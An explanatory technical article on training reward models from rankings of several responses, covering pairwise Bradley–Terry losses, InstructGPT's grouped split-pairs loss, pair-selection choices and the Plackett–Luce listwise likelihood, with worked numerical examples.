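# Listwise and K-wise ranking losses for training reward models on rankings of several responses

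## From pairwise comparisons to rankings of several responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human or AI judgements of which responses are better, then use its scores to improve the language model that writes the responses. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

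The simplest judgement is a pairwise comparison, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In many datasets, annotators instead see K responses (four, seven or nine) to the same prompt at once and choose among them or rank them. The loss used to train a reward model on such data, which is the quantity that training reduces, can treat each ranking as a set of separate pairs or as a whole. A loss computed jointly on the scores of all K responses is called a listwise, or K-wise, loss.

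### How a reward model works and what it is for

A reward model is built from an existing language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each token. Ordinarily, a final layer uses that vector to predict the next token. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues instead gave their model a linear layer with random starting weights that outputs one number. In the default design that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this layer reads the hidden state at the last token, after the network has processed the prompt and the entire response. The model scores each response without the competing responses as input. r(x, y) denotes the score of response y to prompt x.

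Researchers learn such a score because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary. Before reward models, researchers often optimised ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. Stiennon and colleagues found that human judges preferred summaries optimised against the reward model to those optimised against ROUGE.

The scores have two main uses. One is reinforcement learning: the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise the raw score. They maximised

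$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where π is the language model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term keeps the language model from drifting towards text unlike anything the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores are unreliable. It also discourages collapse onto a single style of answer.

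The other use, which needs no further training of the language model, is to sample several responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested both uses in *ULTRAFEEDBACK* with a 13-billion-parameter reward model called UltraRM. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, single samples from their chat model won 76.53% of the time. The better of two samples won 84.64% of the time, and the best of sixteen won 91.54%. Training the chat model with PPO against the same reward model raised its average win rate over three benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%.

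Picking the best sample depends only on which response scores highest. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, because the algorithm trades each point of reward against the penalty. A loss that produces the right order but the wrong gaps can therefore work better for picking the best sample than for reinforcement learning.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the pairwise loss

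People who compare the same two responses often disagree. In the summarisation project, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A sensible training rule therefore treats each judgement as a noisy sign of quality, and the standard way to do so is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

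$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Reward models can output any real number, so it is convenient to write the strength as an exponential, $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The log odds of preferring i to j equal the difference of the two rewards. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points to 95%.

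Training runs this model in reverse. The judgements are known and the scores are not, so the trainer looks for the scores that make the observed judgements most probable. Let Δ be the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the other one. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right).$$

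Both forms appear in the literature, and Lambert shows that they are the same function. Training minimises the average of L over the dataset.

The gradient, the direction and strength of the correction, is just as compact. With $r_w$ for the preferred response's score and $r_l$ for the other's,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = +\sigma(-\Delta).$$

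Gradient descent pushes the preferred response's score up and the other response's score down with equal strength, σ(−Δ), which is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong outcome.

| Lead of the preferred response (Δ) | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
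| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The correction is strong for a pair in the wrong order and weak for a pair that the model already separates correctly by two points. It never reaches zero, so each further pass over the same data widens the gaps slightly. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for only one pass to avoid overfitting. The network computes all scores from shared weights θ, and by the chain rule the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)\,(\nabla_\theta r_w - \nabla_\theta r_l)$. Changing the weights for one pair also shifts the scores of other responses, which is how the model generalises to text that no annotator has judged.

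### Why only differences count

Suppose someone adds the same constant c to the scores of all responses to a prompt. Every exponential gains a factor $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r_i+c}}{e^{r_i+c}+e^{r_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{r_i}}{e^c\,(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}.$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the probabilities, the loss and its gradient unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the comparisons provide no direct evidence that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 1 on another.

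Developers usually fix the zero point by convention. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A single shift sets the overall average but doesn't change any offsets between prompts. In principle, these offsets are harmless for the two uses above. They don't change which sample scores highest for a prompt, and in reinforcement learning they add the same amount to a prompt's expected reward whatever the language model writes.

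Doubling all the scores preserves their order but turns a one-point lead into a two-point lead, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 73% to 88%. The comparisons therefore carry information about the size of the gaps, through how consistently annotators prefer one kind of response to another.

### Why annotators see more than two responses

An annotator has to read and understand the prompt, which may be a long article or a technical question, before judging any responses. Showing more responses per prompt spreads that effort across them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave this reason in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* for asking people to choose among four responses.

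Suppose an annotator takes 60 seconds to read a prompt and 20 seconds to read each response. One pairwise comparison then takes 100 seconds, and six comparisons on six separate prompts take 600. Reading four responses to the same prompt takes 140 seconds, and a complete ranking of the four gives K(K−1)/2 = 6 pairwise results, at about 23 seconds each. The real saving is smaller, since ranking four texts takes more thought than choosing between two. The six results are also worth less than six separate comparisons, because they all concern one prompt and some follow from others. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, ranking A above C requires no new judgement.

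### The forms the data take

In **best-of-K choice**, the annotator picks the best response and doesn't rank the rest. A large recent example is Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Annotators chose one preferred response out of four. Each choice gives the preference in three of the six possible pairs, the winner against each loser. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used these pairs to convert 3,144 four-way choices from the dataset's English part into 9,432 pairwise comparisons.

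The choice of candidates limits what a reward model can learn from any of these formats. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a language model in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets, averaged over models, included a response expressing traditional values. An annotator who wanted such a response usually could not express that preference. When the researchers instead prompted a model to write all four responses together, with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%, and they used that method to build Community Alignment.

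In a **full ranking**, the annotator orders all K responses from best to worst. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of the same name, built by more than 13,000 volunteers. Contributors ranked two or more replies to the same message, and the project merged several people's rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that gives priority to the clearest majorities. The merging produces one ranking per message, so a trainer who uses only that ranking can't tell a unanimous preference from a narrow one.

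**Ranking with ties.** When responses are equally good, a strict order forces the annotator to invent a difference. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven responses per prompt using both ">" and "=", then repeated the ranking five times on the same responses, shuffling their order each time. Only 8.4% of top-ranked responses came top in all five runs, and only 20.2% of bottom-ranked responses came bottom in all five. Devine attributes this to many responses being nearly interchangeable, and argues that human judges would also struggle to rank "Paris" against "Paris is the capital of France". Much of the fine order in a long ranking may therefore be noise, even when the ranking contains no ties. Ties also raise a technical problem because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that every pair has a winner, so the trainer has to drop the tied pairs or extend the model.

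**Ratings converted to an order.** Annotators can also grade each response on a scale, and the trainer then sorts the responses by grade. The best-known dataset built this way is UltraFeedback, from the same project as UltraRM. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each one. GPT-4 then graded every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each response's overall rating is the average of its four grades. If the ratings are 4.75, 4.25, 4.25 and 2.00, for instance, the middle two responses tie, which leaves five of the six pairs usable. Six pairs for every instruction would come to 383,802, but the dataset yielded 340,025, and ties presumably account for most of the difference.

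GPT-4 saw all four responses in one prompt when it gave these grades, so the grades were already partly comparative. Cui and colleagues also trained a version of UltraRM on overall grades that GPT-4 had given to each response separately. On a set of human comparisons that neither version had trained on, accuracy was 62.0% with the separate grades and 65.2% with the joint ones. The joint grades were also more detailed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing the responses side by side.

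Sorting discards the distance between grades, so 4.75 against 2.00 is treated the same as 4.75 against 4.25. UltraRM's loss, −log σ(Δ − m), keeps some of that information by subtracting a margin m from the lead Δ, with a larger m for pairs whose grades are further apart. Lambert reports that discarding the distances is still the most common practice, and that Meta used a margin for its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

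### An example with four responses

One small case will serve for comparing the losses. An annotator reads a prompt with four responses and ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst. The reward model, partway through training, gives them these scores:

| Response | Annotator's rank | Current score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | −1 |

The reward model ranks the bottom two responses correctly but swaps the top two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its scores imply a 27% chance that an annotator prefers A to B. A developer who used the reward model to pick the best of these four responses would get B. Scores of 101, 102, 100 and 99 would imply the same ranking and probabilities.

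The trainer now has three options. The first is to split the ranking into its six pairs and average the logistic loss over them, which gives the split-pairs loss. The second is to model the whole order as a single event with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry in which the judge draws the best response with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, then the next best from those left, and so on. The third is to use another listwise objective, and research on search engines, which also have to rank many items, offers plenty. The split-pairs and Plackett–Luce losses are identical for two responses but can correct the same scores differently for three or more.

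## Splitting a ranking into pairs and training on them together

The split-pairs loss is the simplest of the three options because it reuses the pairwise loss unchanged. Its best-known use is in InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models for which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine responses. Training on all the pairs from a ranking together produced a good reward model, while scattering the same pairs through the dataset produced a poor one.

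### InstructGPT's training procedure

Labelers first rated each response separately, from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses to a prompt, and OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The reward model's loss used only the ranking. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts from labelers and customers of OpenAI's API.

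Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for language models of every size, up to 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss (the loss on data held out from training), but their training was less stable, and they would have required far more compute during reinforcement learning. The final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public language datasets. Starting from plain GPT-3, or from the model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, gave similar results.

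To write the loss, number the responses to one prompt from best to worst, and let $r_i$ be the score of the response in position i. The loss for that prompt is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}.$$

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, with the higher-ranked response first. The factor in front turns the sum into an average. Four responses give 6 pairs, and nine give 36. With two responses there is only one pair, so the formula reduces to the ordinary pairwise loss.

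All the pairs from one prompt form a single element of the batch, the set of examples used for one update of the weights. Ouyang and colleagues put 64 prompts in each batch, so one update could use up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. They trained for one epoch (a single pass over the data) with a learning rate that fell gradually from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to a tenth of that value. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly made the validation loss worse.

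In outline, the procedure looks like this:

```
for batch in groups of 64 prompts:            # one pass over the data
    total = 0
    for prompt, responses, rank in batch:
        K = number of responses
        r = [score(prompt, y) for y in responses]      # K forward passes
        pair_losses = [-log_sigmoid(r[i] - r[j])
                       for every i, j with rank[i] better than rank[j]]
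        total += sum(pair_losses) / (K * (K - 1) / 2)
    update the weights once, using the gradient of total / 64
```

Tied responses never satisfy the condition in the inner loop, so the loss omits tied pairs, as InstructGPT did. If a labeler picks one winner out of nine responses and ties the rest, only 8 of the 36 pairs remain, so dividing by 36 gives that prompt less weight than one without ties. Dividing by the number of remaining pairs would restore its weight.

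A trainer can also keep the ties. In *Command A* (2025), the technical report on its language model of that name, Cohere describes a reward model trained on soft labels, where the target for a pair is a probability instead of a definite winner. Reliable tied pairs get a target of 0.5, and the loss becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie teaches the model to close the gap between them. InstructGPT's rule leaves any gap in place.

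### The loss on the four-response example

The annotator's order is A, B, C, D and the current scores are 1, 2, 0 and −1. The six pairs contribute as follows:

| Pair, preferred response first | Lead Δ | Loss | Size of the correction, σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| A, D | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| B, C | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| B, D | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
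| C, D | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |

The losses sum to about 2.24, and the split-pairs loss is their mean, 0.37. More than half of the total comes from the one pair the model ranks in the wrong order.

Each response takes part in three pairs, and its gradient is the sum of three corrections. That sum has a simple interpretation. For the summed loss,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) \;-\; w_i,$$

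where $w_i$ is the number of responses that the annotator ranked below response i. The first term is the number of pairwise wins that the current scores predict for the response, and the second is the number it actually had.

| Response | Predicted wins | Actual wins | Gradient of the summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.88 | 3 | −1.12 |
| B | 2.56 | 2 | +0.56 |
| C | 1.12 | 1 | +0.12 |
| D | 0.44 | 0 | +0.44 |

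Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so A rises and the other three fall. B falls most because the model scores it too high. D falls more than C even though the model already places D last. All three of D's pairs push it down, whereas the upward push on C from its pair with D exactly cancels the downward push from its pair with A. Dividing by six gives the gradients of the split-pairs loss, which are −0.187 for A, +0.094 for B, +0.020 for C and +0.073 for D.

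The six pairs reduce to four numbers, the gradients $g_i$ of the loss with respect to each response's reward $r_i$. The gradient with respect to the network's weights is $\sum_i g_i \nabla_\theta r_i$, so the computer has to process each response only once, however many pairs it belongs to.

### Why shuffled pairs overfit

Before settling on this design, Ouyang and colleagues split every ranking into pairs, shuffled the pairs into one large dataset and trained on each pair as a separate example. The reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data.

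Their explanation is that the network trains on each response repeatedly. In a shuffled dataset, a response from a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, each used in a separate update, so one pass over the pairs trains on that response eight times. By the second or third time, the network has already adjusted its weights to the response. It can lower the loss further by recognising the wording, without learning anything about quality that would carry over to new prompts. When all the pairs from a ranking share one update, the network scores each response once, before any of those pairs has changed its weights.

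Grouping the pairs and averaging them changes several things at once:

| For one prompt, in one pass | Shuffled pairs | Grouped and averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Updates that use each response | K − 1 (3 for K = 4, 8 for K = 9) | 1 |
| Weight of the prompt in the loss | K(K−1)/2 (6 or 36) | 1 |
| Responses the network has to process | K(K−1) (12 or 72) | K (4 or 9) |

Grouping a ranking's pairs and averaging their losses have separate effects. A trainer could shuffle the pairs but multiply each pair's loss by 1/(K choose 2), which would give prompts equal weight but leave the repetition in place. Or the trainer could group the pairs and add their losses without averaging, which would remove the repetition but let a ranking of nine responses count six times as much as a ranking of four. Lambert credits InstructGPT's design with both reducing overfitting to individual prompts and preventing prompts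 with many responses from dominating. The saving in computation depends only on grouping, since two pairs can share a response's score only if the model's weights stay the same between them.

The better weighting is less obvious than the formula makes it look. A ranking of nine responses surely teaches the model more than a ranking of four, so weighting every prompt equally undervalues the longer ranking. But its 36 pairs overlap heavily, so counting each pair fully overvalues it. The choice doesn't matter when every prompt has the same number of responses and no ties.

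Shuffling the pairs can also change the amount of training. With a fixed number of examples per batch, training on shuffled pairs takes at least six times as many updates as training on whole InstructGPT rankings. Some of the overfitting may have come from these extra updates, in which case a larger batch or a much smaller learning rate would have reduced it. Learning-rate changes of up to 50% hardly mattered, but that range is too narrow to settle the question.

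Ouyang and colleagues report that grouping gave "much improved validation accuracy and log loss". They divided their data by user, so the validation prompts came from people who weren't in the training set, and the improvement was in generalisation. They give no ablation table and no accuracy for the shuffled version, so readers can't tell how large the gain was or how it varied with K.

Later projects also found that repeating data makes reward models worse. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on one preferred and one rejected response per prompt, in batches of 256. It tried longer schedules, but a single epoch gave the best results. Cohere reports in *Command A* that reward models memorise heavily and that a second epoch over the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". It therefore trained for one epoch on about 4 million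 lower-quality samples, then ran a second stage on about 350,000 better ones. Both results support the link between repetition and overfitting, but neither project compared shuffled with grouped pairs, so the specific claim about rankings still rests mainly on OpenAI's account.

### Keeping a prompt's responses in one batch

Grouping requires more memory. Sixty-four prompts with nine responses each make 576 texts, each up to about 2,000 tokens long in InstructGPT's case. A trainer with less hardware can process the prompts in smaller portions and add up the gradients before updating the weights, which gives the same result. But all the responses to one prompt have to contribute to the same update.

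In *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) relaxed that requirement for a Chinese-language reward model. Their larger training set had 27,861 prompts, with a little over five responses each, and 332,370 comparisons. The program fills each batch greedily and moves any of a prompt's responses that don't fit to a later batch. The loss covers only pairs whose responses are in the same batch. If three of a prompt's five responses fit in one batch and the other two go into the next, training uses 3 + 1 = 4 of the ten pairs.

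This rule drops comparisons so that no response appears in more than one batch. Wen and colleagues cite InstructGPT's overfitting and the saving in computation as reasons. They did not compare the rule with other ways of batching, so their model's high accuracy on their own Chinese benchmark could be due as much to the data as to the rule.

They also added the average of $r^2$ over all responses to the loss, to stabilise training. The pairwise terms leave the zero point of the scores free, and the squared term fixes it by pulling each prompt's average score towards zero. The squared term also discourages large gaps between scores.

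Lambert describes grouped, averaged updates as the usual practice for data with several responses per prompt. Descriptions of individual training runs are often less specific. For example, Cohere packs several preference pairs into one training sample for efficiency but does not say whether those pairs come from the same prompt.

### Which pairs to keep

A trainer doesn't have to use all the pairs. Three common alternatives are to keep only adjacent pairs, to compare the best response with each of the others, or to draw one pair at random. On the running example, they give these average losses and gradients:

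| Pairs used | Number of pairs | Mean loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 0.374 | −0.187 | +0.094 | +0.020 | +0.073 |
| Adjacent only | 3 | 0.584 | −0.244 | +0.204 | −0.050 | +0.090 |
| Best against the rest | 3 | 0.584 | −0.373 | +0.244 | +0.090 | +0.040 |
| One at random (average over draws) | 1 | 0.374 | −0.187 | +0.094 | +0.020 | +0.073 |

The choice of pairs even determines whether C's score rises or falls. Training on all pairs lowers it slightly, while training on only the adjacent pairs raises it, because the pair in which C loses to A is left out.

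**One random pair** gives, on average, the same gradient as all pairs, but with much more noise. A single draw might be the misordered pair A, B, with a loss of 1.31, or the easy pair B, D, with a loss of 0.05. No response appears twice in a pass, and the network processes two texts per prompt. This wastes annotation, since half of a four-response ranking goes unused.

Sampling makes more sense when labels are easy to obtain. In *SemOPT* (2026), a project on programs that solve optimisation problems, the researchers had sets of correct and incorrect programs for each problem, and drew a winner from the first set and a loser from the second. They argue that matching a correct program with several incorrect ones enlarges the effective training set and discourages the model from fitting surface patterns. But the correct program then appears several times, which InstructGPT's experience suggests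 is a risk.

**Best against the rest** pairs the winner with each of the other responses and is the natural choice for best-of-K data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) splits about 45,800 four-response turns from Community Alignment into about 137,000 pairs, three per turn. The winner appears in all three pairs and each loser in only one. If a trainer shuffles such pairs, only the responses that annotators chose are repeated.

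Adjacent pairs are misleading as statistical data, even though they imply all the other pairs in a ranking. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, worked out which selections of pairs recover the true rewards from unlimited data if people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model. For each position in the ranking, the trainer must compare the response there with every response below it, at equal weight, or with none of them. Using all pairs meets this condition, as does comparing only the top response with each of the others. Using only adjacent pairs violates it when there are three or more responses.

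Suppose three responses have strengths 4, 2 and 1, so that annotators should prefer the strongest to the weakest by odds of 4 to 1. The most common ranking, with a probability of 38%, is the correct order, which puts the middle response between the other two. A trainer who keeps only adjacent pairs therefore loses the strongest response's win over the weakest in those cases. In the rankings where the two are adjacent, the odds are only 2.75 to 1. The odds for the other two pairs also shrink, from 2 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 and 1.8 to 1. A reward model fitted to these pairs would still put the three responses in the right order, but the gaps between their scores would be too small, which matters mainly for reinforcement learning.

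Using all pairs avoids this bias because the Plackett–Luce model gives any two responses in a ranking the same odds as the Bradley–Terry model would. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) makes this argument and notes a drawback, which is that training treats pairs from the same ranking as independent when they are not. The guarantee also requires full rankings, or partial ones of a suitable kind. According to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), using every available pair from partial rankings and weighting them equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Under Zhao and Xia's condition, this happens, for example, when annotators pick the best and worst of four responses, because the middle two are each compared with the worst but not with each other.

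### Inferable pairs in the scientists' ratings study

Despite its bias, the adjacent-pairs rule has had one notable success. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate five AI-generated hypotheses based on the researchers' recent papers. Usable ratings came from 5,259 scientists, who scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The team sorted each scientist's five hypotheses by their ratings on each quality, then trained a reward model on the adjacent pairs, using a loss with a margin proportional to the difference in ratings.

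A ranking of five hypotheses gives ten pairs. When the team included pairs that follow from others by transitivity, training accuracy approached 90% while held-out accuracy stayed below 60%. The team then kept only the four pairs of hypotheses that were next to each other in the ranking, leaving out ties. With those pairs, a reward model built on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, levelled off at about 61% test accuracy, and its training accuracy stayed close to that.

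Most of the change is therefore in training accuracy. Accuracy on new pairs rose from somewhere under 60% to about 61%, which may be a small gain. The inferable pairs are easier, because hypotheses two or more places apart usually differ more in quality than neighbours do. Bao and colleagues removed these pairs from their main test set. If they used the same test set for the overfitted model, its training accuracy included the easier pairs and its test accuracy didn't, which would account for part of the gap between the two.

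The team's explanation is that the extra pairs are redundant. In this dataset even their margins are redundant, because the difference in ratings between the first and third hypotheses is the sum of the differences between the first and second and between the second and third. But dropping the pairs also cuts repetition. Each hypothesis appears four times with all ten pairs, and 1.6 times on average with only the four consecutive pairs. InstructGPT's grouping reduces this same count to one, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation just as well.

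Bao and colleagues describe their pair selection, loss and learning rates, but not whether all the pairs from one scientist entered the same update, so it is unclear which explanation is right. If the pairs were spread across updates, the study reproduced InstructGPT's overfitting in a new setting, and grouping all ten might have prevented it without discarding any. If the pairs were already together, grouping did not prevent overfitting here, and InstructGPT's remedy is less general than its wide adoption suggests. A run with all ten pairs in one averaged update would test this.

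Some independent evidence suggests that the easy pairs themselves may be a problem. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets, with each pair appearing in 20 of the 25. They compared how well the models predicted a pair when it had been in the training data and when it hadn't. Including a pair in training improved its prediction most when people had rated the two responses far apart. A wide difference in human ratings helped much less on held-out pairs. The models seemed to reduce their loss by memorising wide gaps on easy examples, although memorising close calls would have been more useful. Splitting a full ranking into all its pairs produces many of these easy examples. However, the experiment varied which users' data the models saw, not which pairs were taken from a ranking.

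Ties complicate the adjacent-pairs rule further. Suppose an annotator ranks A above B, ties B with C, and ranks C above D. Dropping the tie leaves only two adjacent pairs, A over B and C over D, which don't imply that A beat C or that B beat D. Training on all pairs except the tie would keep five of the six comparisons. Ties between neighbours are likely to be common when annotators rate five items on a nine-point scale, so a trainer who wants to remove only redundant pairs has to check what each ranking still implies without its ties.

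## The Plackett–Luce likelihood of a whole ranking

The split-pairs loss treats the six pairs in a ranking of four as if the annotator had judged each one separately. The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability to the whole order, and training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' orders as probable as possible. If people rank as the model assumes, both approaches recover the same rewards from unlimited data. But on a single ranking, one can raise a response's reward while the other lowers it.

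### Ranking as repeated choice

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. Each item $i$ then has a fixed strength $p_i$, and a judge choosing from a set $S$ picks item $i$ with probability $p_i / \sum_{j \in S} p_j$. If the strength is written as $e^{r_i}$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, this probability is the softmax of the values $r_j$ over $S$.

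*Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which describes a statistical software package, builds a ranking from a series of such choices. The judge picks the best item from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. The statistician Robin Plackett derived the same model in 1975. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the order is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

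The product stops at K − 1 because the last response has no competitors left. With two responses, the only factor is the Bradley–Terry probability.

In the running example, the annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, D, and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 0 and −1. The model gives A a 23.7% chance of being picked first, then B an 84.4% chance against C and D, then C a 73.1% chance against D. The probability of the whole ranking is the product, 14.6%. The most probable order is B, A, C, D, which ranks the responses from highest score to lowest and has a probability of 31.3%.

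Multiplying the six pairwise probabilities gives 10.6% instead, but that figure isn't the probability of a ranking. If all four scores are equal, each of the 24 possible orders gets (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, for a total of only 37.5%. The other 62.5% is the probability of results that no ranking can produce, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Repeated choice avoids this problem. Ragain and Ugander (2018) proved in *Choosing to Rank* that its probabilities add up to 1 whatever rule governs the individual choices. They also proved that, for a prime number of items, any other method that has this property and treats all items alike is a reordered version of repeated choice, such as picking the worst item first.

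### Ranking by sorting noisy rewards

The same model follows from a different account of what annotators do. Suppose an annotator forms one impression of each response, equal to its true reward plus a random error, and sorts the responses by these impressions:

$$X_i = r_i + G_i, \qquad P(G_i \le g) = \exp(-e^{-g}).$$

The errors are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail towards high values. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) credits the link between this construction and the Plackett–Luce model to a 1977 paper by John Yellott.

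To see the link, replace each impression with $T_i = e^{-X_i}$. The highest impression becomes the smallest $T$, and

$$P(T_i > t) = P(X_i < -\log t) = \exp(-t\,e^{r_i}).$$

This is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate $e^{r_i}$. The ranking is therefore the outcome of a race in which better responses tend to finish earlier. Response i finishes first with probability

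$$\int_0^\infty e^{r_i}\, e^{-t e^{r_i}} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-t e^{r_j}}\, dt = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

which is the softmax again. Waiting times of this kind have no memory, so once the winner has finished, the race among the others starts afresh. The next finisher is another softmax draw, from the responses that remain.

The match depends on the Gumbel distribution. Ragain and Ugander note that with other kinds of noise, sorting one set of impressions gives a different ranking model from choosing repeatedly with fresh impressions.

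### Why pairs from a ranking follow Bradley–Terry

In the noisy-sorting account, whether A ranks above C depends only on the impressions of A and C, because the other responses cannot change which of the two is higher. The probability that A ranks above C is therefore $\sigma(r_A - r_C)$, the same as if only those two were compared.

Adding up the probabilities of all the rankings that place one response above another gives the same probability for that pair as the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if three responses have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the strongest can beat the weakest by coming first, with probability 4/7, or by coming second after the middle response, with probability 2/7 × 4/5. The total is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, which matches the ratio of their strengths.

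The argument extends to any subset. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) gives the formula, which is the original formula without the missing items. A trainer can therefore delete a corrupted response from a ranking of seven and use the remaining six without adjustment.

The right rewards therefore minimize the expected split-pairs loss, even though the loss treats the pairs as independent. If an annotator overrates A, that error affects all three of A's pairs. The Plackett–Luce likelihood accounts for this dependence.

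### The loss and its gradient

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum over stages:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left[\log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j} - r_k\right].$$

Each term is the loss of an ordinary classifier that has to pick response k from those still available. The derivative with respect to one reward is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{\min(i,\,K-1)} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}} \;-\; \mathbf{1}[i<K].$$

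The sum adds the response's softmax shares over every stage at which it was available, which gives the reward model's prediction of how many times the annotator picks it. The last term is the number of times the annotator actually picked it, which is 1 for every response except the one ranked last. In the split-pairs gradient, the corresponding quantities are predicted and actual pairwise wins.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
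|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage loss | 1.440 | 0.170 | 0.313 | 1.923 |
| Gradient on A | 0.237 − 1 | | | −0.763 |
| Gradient on B | 0.644 | 0.844 − 1 | | +0.488 |
| Gradient on C | 0.087 | 0.114 | 0.731 − 1 | −0.068 |
| Gradient on D | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.269 | +0.343 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises A and C and lowers B and D. The split-pairs loss also raises A and lowers B and D, but it lowers C.

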